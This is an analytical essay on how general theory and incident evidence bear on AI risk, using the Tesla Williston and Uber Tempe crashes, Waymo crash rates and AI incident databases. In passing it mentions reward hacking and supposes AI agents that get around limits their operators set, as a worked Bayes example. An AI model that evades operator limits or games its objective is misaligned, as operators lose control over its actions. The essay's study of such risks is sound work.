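# General Theory and Incident Evidence in the Study of AI Risk

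## General claims, incident knowledge and how they differ

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) reason from both general claims and incident knowledge. General claims are statements about what AI systems of a certain kind, or in a certain kind of situation, would tend to do or could do. They can cover systems that nobody has built yet. Incident knowledge is what people know about one event involving an AI system, whether from records, news reports or an official investigation. Forecasters use both to estimate the probability of a future catastrophe, and legislators use both to decide what precautions to require. The dispute over how much weight each deserves is older than AI, and the answer depends partly on how clearly the two can be distinguished.

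Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, pair a general claim about AI risk with a particular incident. The general claim is that an AI agent, meaning a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of an objective, can do harm while it is still learning how to act. They took this claim from a list of safety problems that Dario Amodei and colleagues drew up in 2016 from a survey of 170 papers. The list calls the problem safe exploration. The incident is a fatal crash on 7 May 2016 near Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance feature, did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky and drove into it. Raji and Dobbe took the details from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. In their view, the claim and the crash are connected because Tesla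 trained new models on data from cars it had already sold, so its customers were in effect testing the product on public roads.

The statements differ in scope, since one covers a whole class of systems and the other a single collision. They also differ in modality (whether something could happen, must happen or did happen) and in basis. The claim about learning agents is based on argument and on models of how such agents work, so critics can challenge it by finding a flaw in the reasoning. The report from Williston is based on records and an investigation, and it fails only if those are false or incomplete.

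### Where the three tests disagree

Scope, modality and basis all give the same verdict on the Williston pair. On many other statements they do not.

| Statement | Scope | Modality | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment: altered street signs fool an image classifier | One set of trials, usually offered as a fact about a class | The misreading did happen; a crash could | Records for the misreading, argument for the crash |
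| Near miss: a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power | One event | The movement did happen; the injury could have | Records for the movement, argument for the injury |
| Accident rate: deaths per passenger mile | A class | Did happen | Records, plus a measure of use |
| Scenario: a dated story of an AI takeover | One imagined event | Could happen | Argument and models |

The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harmful events involving AI, considered a news article headlined "Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms" and decided that it did not describe an incident, because nobody had yet exploited the vulnerability. They were right that no harm had occurred, but the system did misread the signs. An experiment like this is good evidence of what a system did, but what would happen on a road still has to be inferred.

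A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Identifying one requires conjecture about what else might have happened, so it needs rules. Atherton and McGregor (2026) give one in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. An event qualifies if a nearby worker has to cut the power to a dangerous robot, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because the built-in safeguard contained the event. The database records qualifying near misses as incidents. For the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, Perset and Aranda (2024) instead reserve "incident" for actual harm in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. They class near misses as "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD's usage is clearer and is the one to keep in mind here, so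 an incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in actual harm.

Aviation adds to the confusion because it uses "incident" for a less serious event than an "accident". In *Defining an "AI Incident"*, the AI Incident Database gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out and an accident if it burns them. People who design reporting systems have to decide for themselves what counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists the "level of risk materialization" as one of seven design dimensions, which amounts to treating modality as a matter of degree.

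Accident rates fail to fit for a different reason. According to the AI Incident Database, air travel's deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. This is a statement about a class, and nobody witnessed the fall, but it concerns what did happen and rests on records. The passenger miles are the exposure, the amount of use that turns a count into a rate. When an analyst uses the rate to predict next year's deaths, the modality shifts from "did" to "could", and the basis also includes an assumption that next year's flights will resemble past ones.

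Scenarios are the easiest of the four to misjudge. A story with dates, companies and a sequence of decisions has the scope of an incident report and reads like one, but it describes what could happen and rests on argument. Its details add no evidence, and each further detail makes the whole story less likely, or at best no more likely, because every part has to come true. Readers can usually tell a claim's scope and modality from the sentence itself, but they have to look up its basis, and mistakes about how much weight to give it tend to start there.

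### The theory inside an incident record

Before anyone can record an incident, someone must decide what counts as an AI system, a cause and a harm. Each decision draws on general beliefs, so incident knowledge does not consist of bare facts against which general claims can be tested.

The OECD's definition of an incident depends on an earlier definition of an AI system, which the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* traces to a recommendation of 2019, revised in 2024. Atherton and McGregor define the system broadly, as the whole "technical or sociotechnical arrangement" in which a capacity such as perception or prediction plays a meaningful role. It can include sensors, human operators and office routines, so the system at Williston could include the driver. They also exclude some events that a newspaper might well describe as AI failures. If a company's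 AI programme exposes employee data through ordinary faults in access control, they exclude the leak because AI played no part in it, even though AI was the purpose of the programme.

Establishing cause is harder. The usual counterfactual test is whether the harm would probably have occurred, in substantially the same way, without the AI system, and nobody can rerun events to find out. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, conclude that the answer can be "unattainable", and that even a law compelling companies to report would leave such gaps. Investigators fill them with what they know about how similar machines and people usually behave. Raji and Dobbe recount that journalists covering the Williston crash concentrated on the engineering fault, the failure to see the truck. The NTSB put "overreliance on automation" among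 the key causes, and faulted Autopilot for monitoring the driver's handling of the steering wheel in a way that did not ensure he was paying attention. Both explanations pass the counterfactual test, since the crash required both the system's failure and the driver's inattention. Choosing between them requires a theory of what a safe car ought to do when its software fails.

The OECD's *Name it to tame it* says that defining an incident first requires defining harm, and acknowledges that some harms, such as damage to a reputation, are hard to measure. Paeth and colleagues describe two cases that are difficult to classify under any definition. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm; many children went into foster care and the government resigned. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm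 came into use, when the harm to the families ended, or whether this was one incident or one for each family. In the other case, YouTube's recommendation system reportedly showed more videos alleging election fraud to viewers who already doubted the result. Whether this harmed anyone depends on whether polarised politics is itself a harm to society. When the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, developed a scheme for classifying AI harms, repeatedly revising the definitions reduced disagreement among trained annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because the annotators had different cultural and personal experiences.

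Incident records depend on theory to varying degrees, but this does not make them arbitrary. The death at Williston would count as a harm under every definition mentioned here, whereas the YouTube case enters the record only because of a contestable judgement about politics. A careful recorder can mark this dependence. One scheme in use at the AI Incident Database, for example, labels each annotation as a known fact or a potential one.

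### General claims that began as cases

General claims and rules also depend on particular cases. The AI Incident Database's rules, for example, grew out of its cases. Its editors kept receiving material that worried them but described no event, like the article on street signs, so they created the category "issue" for it. The general claim that people come to rely too much on automation was already well studied in aircraft autopilots and other machines before the NTSB applied it to a Tesla. Reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure without achieving the measure's purpose, has a similar history.

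Researchers can also use cases to amend a claim that began as theory. One item on the 2016 list is scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system when proper checks take too many resources to make often. Raji and Dobbe tested it against a cancer treatment tool that IBM built from its Watson system. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on the tool over five years. Privacy law kept patient records out of reach, so the tool's makers trained it on official guidelines and journal articles. Then regulators approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, and doctors revised the guidelines for treating lung cancer. Four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. No physician was ever confident enough to use the tool on actual patients, and the programme closed. The difficulty of checking the system, which had worried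 the theorists, was only part of the trouble, because its makers also lacked access to the setting in which it would have to work. Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers should validate safety problems inductively, against real deployments. They picked a handful of cases to fit the categories, so their evidence can show that the categories leave something out but not how often.

A case is usually linked to a general claim by a mechanism, the chain of causes by which a kind of system produces a kind of outcome. At Williston the software did not recognise the truck, so the car did not slow, the collision warning did not sound and the emergency brakes did not engage. The driver was relying on the software and did nothing. The general pattern is that people stop watching a machine that seldom requires them to intervene, so they are not watching when it does. An analyst can look for the same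 pattern in a hospital or a bank.

The other link between incidents and general claims is a reference class, the set of past events that an analyst considers similar enough to an event to use in estimating its probability. The Williston crash belongs to the class of car crashes, the much smaller class of crashes with driver assistance switched on, and the class of failures of human supervision over machines. Each class gives a different estimate for the next crash, and an analyst cannot choose between them from the records alone. The choice is even harder for human extinction, which has never happened.

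### Flyvbjerg's defence of the single case

Social scientists argued about these matters long before AI researchers did. The most cited defence of the particular case is Flyvbjerg's *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006), which argues against the beliefs that general knowledge is worth more than knowledge of particulars and that nobody can generalise from one case.

Bent Flyvbjerg gives two arguments for valuing concrete knowledge over general theory. The first is that people who learn only rules remain beginners, because experts work from intimate knowledge of several thousand concrete cases. The second is that the study of human affairs has never produced a predictive theory and probably cannot, so he considers concrete knowledge "more valuable than the vain search for predictive theories and universals". He still thinks rules are important in every field, especially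 for novices, but he objects to making them the highest goal.

Both arguments are weaker when applied to AI risk, but each still has some force. An expert whose skill comes from cases can draw on several thousand examples of chatbots' factual errors, but on none of an AI catastrophe. The argument from the failure of social science applies to people and institutions, and an AI system is also an artefact that an experimenter can run again under altered conditions. Still, much of what the NTSB found at Williston concerned a driver's habits and a company's design choices, and Flyvbjerg's doubts about prediction apply to those as much as to city planning.

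The standard objection to studying a single case is that an observer cannot tell which of its features matter. Any event has thousands of features, and without other cases for comparison, the observer may mistake a peculiarity of this one for a property of the class. Flyvbjerg quotes a dictionary of sociology's claim that a case study "cannot provide reliable information about the broader class". He also quotes the psychologist Donald Campbell, who in 1966 thought such studies "of almost no scientific value" but later became one of their strongest defenders.

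Flyvbjerg replies that whether a case supports a general claim depends on how it is chosen. An occupational medicine clinic wanted to know whether organic solvents caused brain damage in workers. It chose one workplace that obeyed every safety regulation, rather than a random sample of firms, because any damage found there would probably appear at less careful firms too. Flyvbjerg calls this a critical case. By the same reasoning, a serious failure at the AI developer with the best safeguards is better evidence about the rest of the industry than a failure at a careless one.

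But to know that a workplace is the most careful one, or a developer the best protected, a researcher must already know a good deal about the others. Flyvbjerg chose the Danish city of Aalborg for a study of power and planning because rational planning was stronger there than anywhere else in the country, so if power could override it in Aalborg, it could do so anywhere in Denmark. Halfway through the work he realised that the local Chamber of Industry and Commerce was also substantially stronger than its counterparts elsewhere, so he could no longer draw that inference. Lukka, Wirén and Rosendahl (2019) argue in *TSElosophers meeting 18 October 2019* that Flyvbjerg neglects the theoretical insight needed to choose a telling case. He had likened studying cases to learning London by walking its streets, and they reply that a map of London is still worth having. They also reject as "blatantly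 wrong" his claim that case studies are more likely to overturn a researcher's preconceptions than to confirm them, because a researcher who spends years in close contact with the people under study is particularly at risk of bias.

The critics seem to be right about this, and AI incidents give them another argument. Nobody selects accidents for their inferential value, and the public hears about one because it was dramatic or because somebody had to report it.

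### What one case can prove

Some of the dispute can be resolved by asking what kind of claim the case is supposed to support. When an event happens, that proves it was possible. The Williston crash proved that a car on Autopilot could fail to detect a truck in its path, and no argument from first principles could have settled the point so firmly. But it proved this only for that system in those conditions. Transfer, the use of what was learned from one system to judge another, requires a reason to think that the same mechanism is at work in both.

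One case can also refute a universal claim. Flyvbjerg borrows Karl Popper's example that a single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white. Suppose an engineer held that whenever a human can override an automated system, the human will prevent disaster. The Williston driver could have overridden his car and did not, which refutes the claim. Sarmiento, Whelan and Sprenger (2018), in *Case Studies and Popperian Falsification*, add that a single observation can falsify only a proposition that claims to apply in all cases. Most warnings about AI concern what systems could do or would tend to do, so one uneventful deployment doesn't refute them. Assurances of safety are quite often universal ("this safeguard stops every such request"), so a single incident can refute them. Even then, the refutation is only as reliable as the record of the incident. Someone defending the engineer's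 claim, for example, can ask whether the override really worked.

One case cannot show how often something happens. If a fleet of automated cars has one fatal crash in its first million miles, the simplest estimate is one death per million miles. Assuming crashes occur independently and at a constant rate, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about one death in 40 million miles to about one in 180,000, a range of more than two hundredfold. This calculation relies on knowing the mileage. For many AI systems, outsiders have no usage figures, and without them a single event puts almost no limit on the rate. Flyvbjerg himself grants that large samples are essential for learning how widespread a phenomenon is in a group.

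### How far one event should move a probability

Between proving that something is possible and measuring how often it occurs there is a good deal of room, and most of the useful reasoning about AI incidents takes place there. An event can make a general claim more probable without proving it. Bayes' rule gives the amount, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

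The prior odds are the odds on a hypothesis before one learns of the event, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose an analyst assigns a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, to the hypothesis that AI agents of a certain type tend to get around the limits their operators set. The analyst then learns that one such agent has done so. The analyst judges that such news had a 40% chance of arriving this year if the hypothesis is true and a 20% chance if it is false, since isolated faults happen anyway. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the posterior odds are 2 to 9 and the probability is 2/11, or about 18%. The news nearly doubles the probability, but the hypothesis is still more likely false than true.

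If the year passes with no news of an incident, the same figures imply that the probability should fall from 10% to a little under 8%, because the chance of no news was 60% if the hypothesis is true and 80% if it is false, a ratio of 0.75. Anyone who would raise an estimate after an incident must be ready to lower it, usually by less, when none occurs.

The difficulty lies in the likelihood ratio, which depends on exposure even for a single event. Suppose an agent breaks its limits once in a thousand deployments if the hypothesis is true, and once in a hundred thousand if it is false. If operators have run a hundred deployments, the chance of at least one breach is about 9.5% if the hypothesis is true and 0.1% if it is false, so a breach multiplies the odds by roughly 95. If they have run a million, at least one breach is almost certain either way. Learning only that a breach has occurred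 then gives a ratio of about 1 and should not change anyone's view of the hypothesis, although a full count of the breaches would be very informative.

Repeated reports can also mislead. Ten articles about one breach are one observation, and an analyst who doubled the odds for each article would go from 10% to 99% because of a single event. Atherton and McGregor guard against the corresponding error in a database by attaching every later report of an event to the same record. The likelihood ratio also depends on what happened. If an operator is found to have switched the limits off, the event is about equally likely whether or not such agents tend to evade limits, and the odds return to 1 to 9.

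## The 2018 Uber self-driving crash: from one investigation to an accident rate

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB could investigate and explain her death in detail even though driverless cars had covered too few miles for anyone to calculate how often they killed people. By the middle of 2026, one company's cars had driven 271 million miles with no human driver, and its analysts could compare their crashes with those of ordinary motorists, though a crash rate doesn't explain why any particular crash happened.

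### Why the car did not stop

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system. The system did all the driving on routes Uber had mapped in advance, while an operator employed by Uber sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The system tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian.

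| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
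| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and previous positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but after most of these changes the software predicted that she would stay where she was. Uber's engineers also didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

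When the system registered an imminent collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed hard braking for one second. The engineers had added this delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the system did not alert her when it began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

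Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road with that braking switched on. The car missed her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Uber filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever checked hers. The company knew that operators broke its phone rule, because it had caught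 18 of them in the previous year and dismissed nine. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It had no safety division, and its head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, also served as safety manager.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed three contributing failures by Uber: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against "automation complacency". It attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture". It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing, as contributing factors.

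Automation complacency is the same lapse of attention as the Williston driver's. Long before Tempe, researchers had found it in air traffic control and simulated industrial monitoring, and had found that people detect failures less well as failures become rarer. People can therefore become less watchful when they supervise a more reliable system. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the sequence of events was "predictable except for the exact time and place". He wrote this after the crash, but the earlier research supports him. Confidence in the general claim was already high, so the crash should hardly change it. The crash is much better evidence about Uber, because a company with effective measures against complacency would have been far less likely to have an operator watching television for a whole trip.

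The NTSB then asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing self-driving cars on public roads. It had investigated only Uber's programme, but extending its findings to other companies is justified because any company that relies on a person to supervise a mostly reliable system has to deal with complacency. The NTSB had also found overreliance on automation in a crash at Culver City, California, in January 2018.

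### Tempe and the 2016 list of problems

The list that Amodei and colleagues published in 2016, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, concerns accidents of a particular kind. The designer has some objective in mind, but the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". The list sorts five problems by where the design process goes wrong:

- **The objective is wrong.** A system may have negative side effects, as when a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because its objective takes no account of vases. It may also engage in reward hacking.
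- **The objective is too expensive to check often.** This is scalable oversight.
- **Something goes wrong in learning.** A system may do harm while it tries out new actions (safe exploration), or it may meet conditions unlike those it trained on (distributional shift).

The Tempe crash is hard to place on this list. Raji and Dobbe put it under safe exploration because Uber was driving on public roads to collect data for its models, which exposed the public to a system still under development that everyone expected to fail sometimes. But when the car hit Herzberg, it was following rules that engineers had written for discarding old positions and delaying the brakes, not trying out new actions. Distributional shift is not a much better fit, since operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers. The crash is probably best described as the result of engineering decisions with too few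 safeguards behind them, and the list has no category for that. The case therefore supports Raji and Dobbe's recommendation that researchers study errors in engineering practice as well as flaws in theoretical design.

Raji and Dobbe go too far when they write that the NTSB declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" to be the official cause of the accident. The NTSB put the operator's inattention first and treated the culture as the source of the contributing failures. Raji and Dobbe also use both car crashes to argue that people's neglect of a safety feature mattered more than its technical function. The NTSB's findings support the milder claim that neglect and technical design both mattered, because the agency also criticised the braking rules and the decision to switch off Volvo's system. The cameras were for reviewing recordings later, so a manager who watched them could have discovered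 the operator's habit in earlier weeks but could not have warned her that night.

Raji and Dobbe's example of negative side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. It led to a class action, *Doe v. Netflix*, over the exposure of subscribers' private records, and Netflix cancelled a further contest. Raji and Dobbe doubt that the company would have given way if US law had protected video records less strictly. They also include harms from building AI systems, such as poor pay for the people who label data and the collection of millions of faces to train facial recognition. These harms are serious, but many of them are not accidents in the 2016 sense, because the companies knew what they were doing. Raji and Dobbe's objection is that the list covers too narrow a subject, which can be true even if every item on it is sound.

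Their third case, IBM's Watson cancer tool, comes closest to a fair test, since its makers did have trouble checking it against the right objective. But because Raji and Dobbe picked all three cases to fit the categories, they could not have discovered that a category had no real cases. In a stricter test, several people would independently sort every crash that the NTSB investigated over some period, and researchers would count the crashes that fit no category.

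Even that test could show only that the list is incomplete. Safe exploration would still be a problem for a robot that learns by trial and error in a hospital, even if no crash so far is an example of it. Raji and Dobbe's call for inductive validation is right if the aim is to decide which problems deserve the most effort now, because that decision requires knowing how often each kind of failure happens.

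### How many miles it takes to demonstrate a death rate

For driverless cars, the simplest frequency to work out is that of a car that has had no fatal failure at all. Let F be the probability of a fatal failure in any one mile, and assume that it is the same for every mile and that failures are independent. The probability of driving n miles without one is then (1 − F)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below F, a tester needs enough miles that a car with rate F would have had only a 5% chance of getting through them without a death:

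(1 − F)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

The last step works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, when F is very small, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to the death rate for human drivers. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 2.996 (which the formula rounds to 3) by 0.0000000109 gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

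By 2018, Uber's test cars had driven far too few miles to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. They had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe loop about 50,000 times, or perhaps 560,000 miles. If nobody had died in those miles, Uber could have ruled out, with 95% confidence, only death rates above about one per 187,000 miles, roughly 490 times the human rate. The successful trips may have reassured the company, but they provided almost no evidence about how often its cars would kill someone.

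The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that no one dies. If one person dies, the test needs about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that if the car's death rate equalled the human one, measuring it to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths. That would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injury rates can be tested over far fewer miles. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a self-driving car injures people less often.

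A commentator objects on their blog, Driverless Future, that Kalra and Paddock should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people and those deaths aren't independent. This correction raises the required driving distance to 291 million miles, which hardly changes the conclusion.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, raised a more important objection. Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about the car except its mileage, but no company would put a car on the road without "abundant precautions" that already give some confidence in it. The contributor would rather ask how much the miles add to that confidence, which can be calculated with Bayes' rule. Suppose that engineers, after tests and simulations, assign an 80% probability to their car being ten times safer than a human driver and 20%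 to its being twice as dangerous. After 100 million miles without a death, little more than a third of Kalra and Paddock's distance, the first probability rises to about 97%.

The objection is correct, but the number of miles needed now depends on that 80%, which comes from general claims about how the software behaves. Someone who trusts those claims less will need more miles. Uber's managers were presumably confident in their precautions too. Both methods also assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same, but developers change the software often. A tester who counts miles driven by an old version is assuming that the new one is at least as safe.

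### Crash rates after 271 million miles

The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo reports only "rider-only" miles, driven with no human in the driver's seat. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, made an early comparison using the 7.14 million miles driven by the end of October 2023. A later study by Waymo staff, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than among human drivers, according to *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* in the trade publication eWeek. Waymo has since published figures on its website for 271.3 million miles driven up to June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco,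 Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Seven of their crashes injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The smallest reduction in injury crashes, 48%, was for rear-end collisions, perhaps because a car can do little about the driver behind it.

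These are Waymo's figures about its own product, and the benchmark involves judgement. Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to correct for the estimated 32% of such crashes that aren't reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate falls to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, which is still almost four times Waymo's. The benchmark also averages over all motorists, including drunk ones, and a sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat. It excludes freeways, so the comparison applies only to surface streets. Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Some adjustment for location is necessary because the human injury rate in San Francisco is more than three times that in Phoenix.

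For injuries, the gap is too large for chance or any of these problems to explain easily. For deaths, Waymo's mileage has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their test requires that nobody die, and Waymo's most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries. The 95% upper limit on the rate of fatal crashes is about 1.1 per 100 million miles if none of the three or so crashes in that category was fatal, and about 2.9 if all three were. The count may also be slightly low, because Waymo records a crash's severity as unknown when it cannot get the police report in time. The US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which in any case includes freeways and motorcycles, is just below this range, so these figures don't yet show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. It is reasonable to infer that cars which so rarely cause serious injuries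 also kill fewer people, but this assumes that the two kinds of crash have similar causes.

### What made a rate possible

Analysts can calculate an accident rate for self-driving cars because they have data on both miles driven and crashes. Waymo knows how many miles its cars drive in each city, and states estimate how far everyone else drives. When Herzberg died, NHTSA's guidance only asked companies to describe their safety plans voluntarily. Under a standing order NHTSA issued in 2021, companies must report every crash in which an airbag deploys or anyone alleges an injury, and the agency can investigate if the reports look inconsistent. Waymo lists the reports it used, so outsiders can check its counts against the public record.

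The third feature is a human baseline. People have driven the same streets for decades, and the police have recorded their crashes under definitions that analysts can roughly match to those for driverless cars. Without this baseline, analysts couldn't judge whether Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles was good or bad. It also helps that traffic injuries are common enough to count and that few people would dispute that a broken leg is a harm.

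An accident rate calculated this way applies only to one company's cars in the places where they drove. Waymo's record in 2026 gives no reason to trust a car like Uber's in 2018, with its factory emergency braking switched off and nobody checking on its operator. To judge another company's car before it has driven hundreds of millions of miles, a regulator still has to ask the kind of questions the NTSB asked in Tempe. Incident rates are usually harder to calculate outside driving, because the public doesn't know how often most AI systems are used.

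## The AI Incident Database and what a collection of cases can support

Outside driving, most public knowledge of AI failures comes from catalogues compiled from the news. The AI Incident Database began as an attempt to copy the aviation industry's habit of archiving and analysing its accidents. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2021) credited that habit with much of the growing safety of air travel, and argued that companies repeated one another's AI mistakes because nobody kept a shared record of them. The Partnership on AI, which technology companies fund and govern jointly with civil society groups, sponsored the project.

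Aviation's records include flight data and the findings of expert investigators, whereas the AI Incident Database stores articles from the popular, trade and academic press. Its third incident covers the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, for which it held 18 reports when McGregor wrote. He wanted several reports of each incident because people often disagree about what happened, in this case about how far technology or human error was to blame. The database's editors can only preserve such disagreements, which an investigator would try to settle. McGregor's other model was Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list used in computer security that gives each known software flaw a number so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. The database numbers its incidents in the same way.

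Anyone can propose an entry by submitting a link to a published report. Software checks the link against the reports already on file, and editors decide whether the report describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. The record includes the report's title, source, author and publication date, and the date of the event. Other organisations can then add their own classifications, for instance of causes or harms, and these need not agree. Grouping is hardest when a popular product fails many people in the same way. For these cases, Paeth and colleagues describe "variants", which share the causes and systems of a known incident and produce similar harms, so one entry may cover a single death or thousands of bad translations.

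McGregor expected the database to help people who design products. Someone about to launch an automatic translation feature, for example, could search for "translate" and learn that police arrested a social media user because software had translated the user's "good morning" as "attack them". One case is enough for that purpose. McGregor also wanted researchers to track incidents "at the population level", for example to see whether incidents involving policing were becoming more frequent. To do that, researchers need to know what a change in the number of entries means.

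### Two catalogues and several counts

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also draws on the news, but it clusters articles into events, whereas the AI Incident Database relies on editors to select and group them. The monitor collects hazards as well as incidents, so the two sources treat near misses differently, which affects their totals.

The AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The latest figures come from *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which in September 2026 merged the database with the OECD monitor and another edited catalogue, the AIAAIC Repository. The two edited catalogues together held 2,872 incidents since 2016. Allmendinger and colleagues removed duplicates and any reports in which no harm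 had occurred or AI had played no part, and the monitor still added 6,129 incidents, about two-thirds of the total of 9,001.

Counts of the same harm can vary widely with the catalogue and the counting method. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, looked for cases in which a chatbot encouraged a US user to commit suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database returned two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But when a language model estimated how many harms each entry covered, the 2025 total came to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of these came from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users showed signs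 of suicidal thinking and the other about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. Depending on what an analyst counts, the increase from 2024 to 2025 was threefold, sixfold, nearly tenfold or several thousandfold.

### What a rising count can mean

Even with a single catalogue and a fixed definition, the number of incidents depends on three quantities:

observed count = exposure × incident rate × share reported

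The incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of use, and the share reported is the fraction of incidents that reach the catalogue. The AI Incident Database's yearly count rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, or by a factor of 1.55. To find out how the incident rate changed, an analyst has to divide by the growth in the other two quantities:

growth in incident rate = 1.55 ÷ (growth in use × growth in share reported)

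If use doubled and the share of incidents reported stayed the same, the result is 0.78, so the incident rate fell by about 22%. If the share reported also doubled, the result is 0.39, so the rate fell by about 61%.

| Use | Share reported | Implied change in incident rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | +55% |
| Doubled | Unchanged | −22% |
| Doubled | Doubled | −61% |
| Doubled | Halved | +55% |

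The same 362 incidents could have been recorded whether AI systems became much safer or much more dangerous per use. The share of incidents reported could plausibly have risen or fallen. Journalists may write more about AI as public interest grows, or they may stop covering errors that no longer surprise anyone. Reports can also arrive late, so a count for a recent year may still grow. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days for incidents involving self-driving cars, though the median for deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people) has been one day since 2021.

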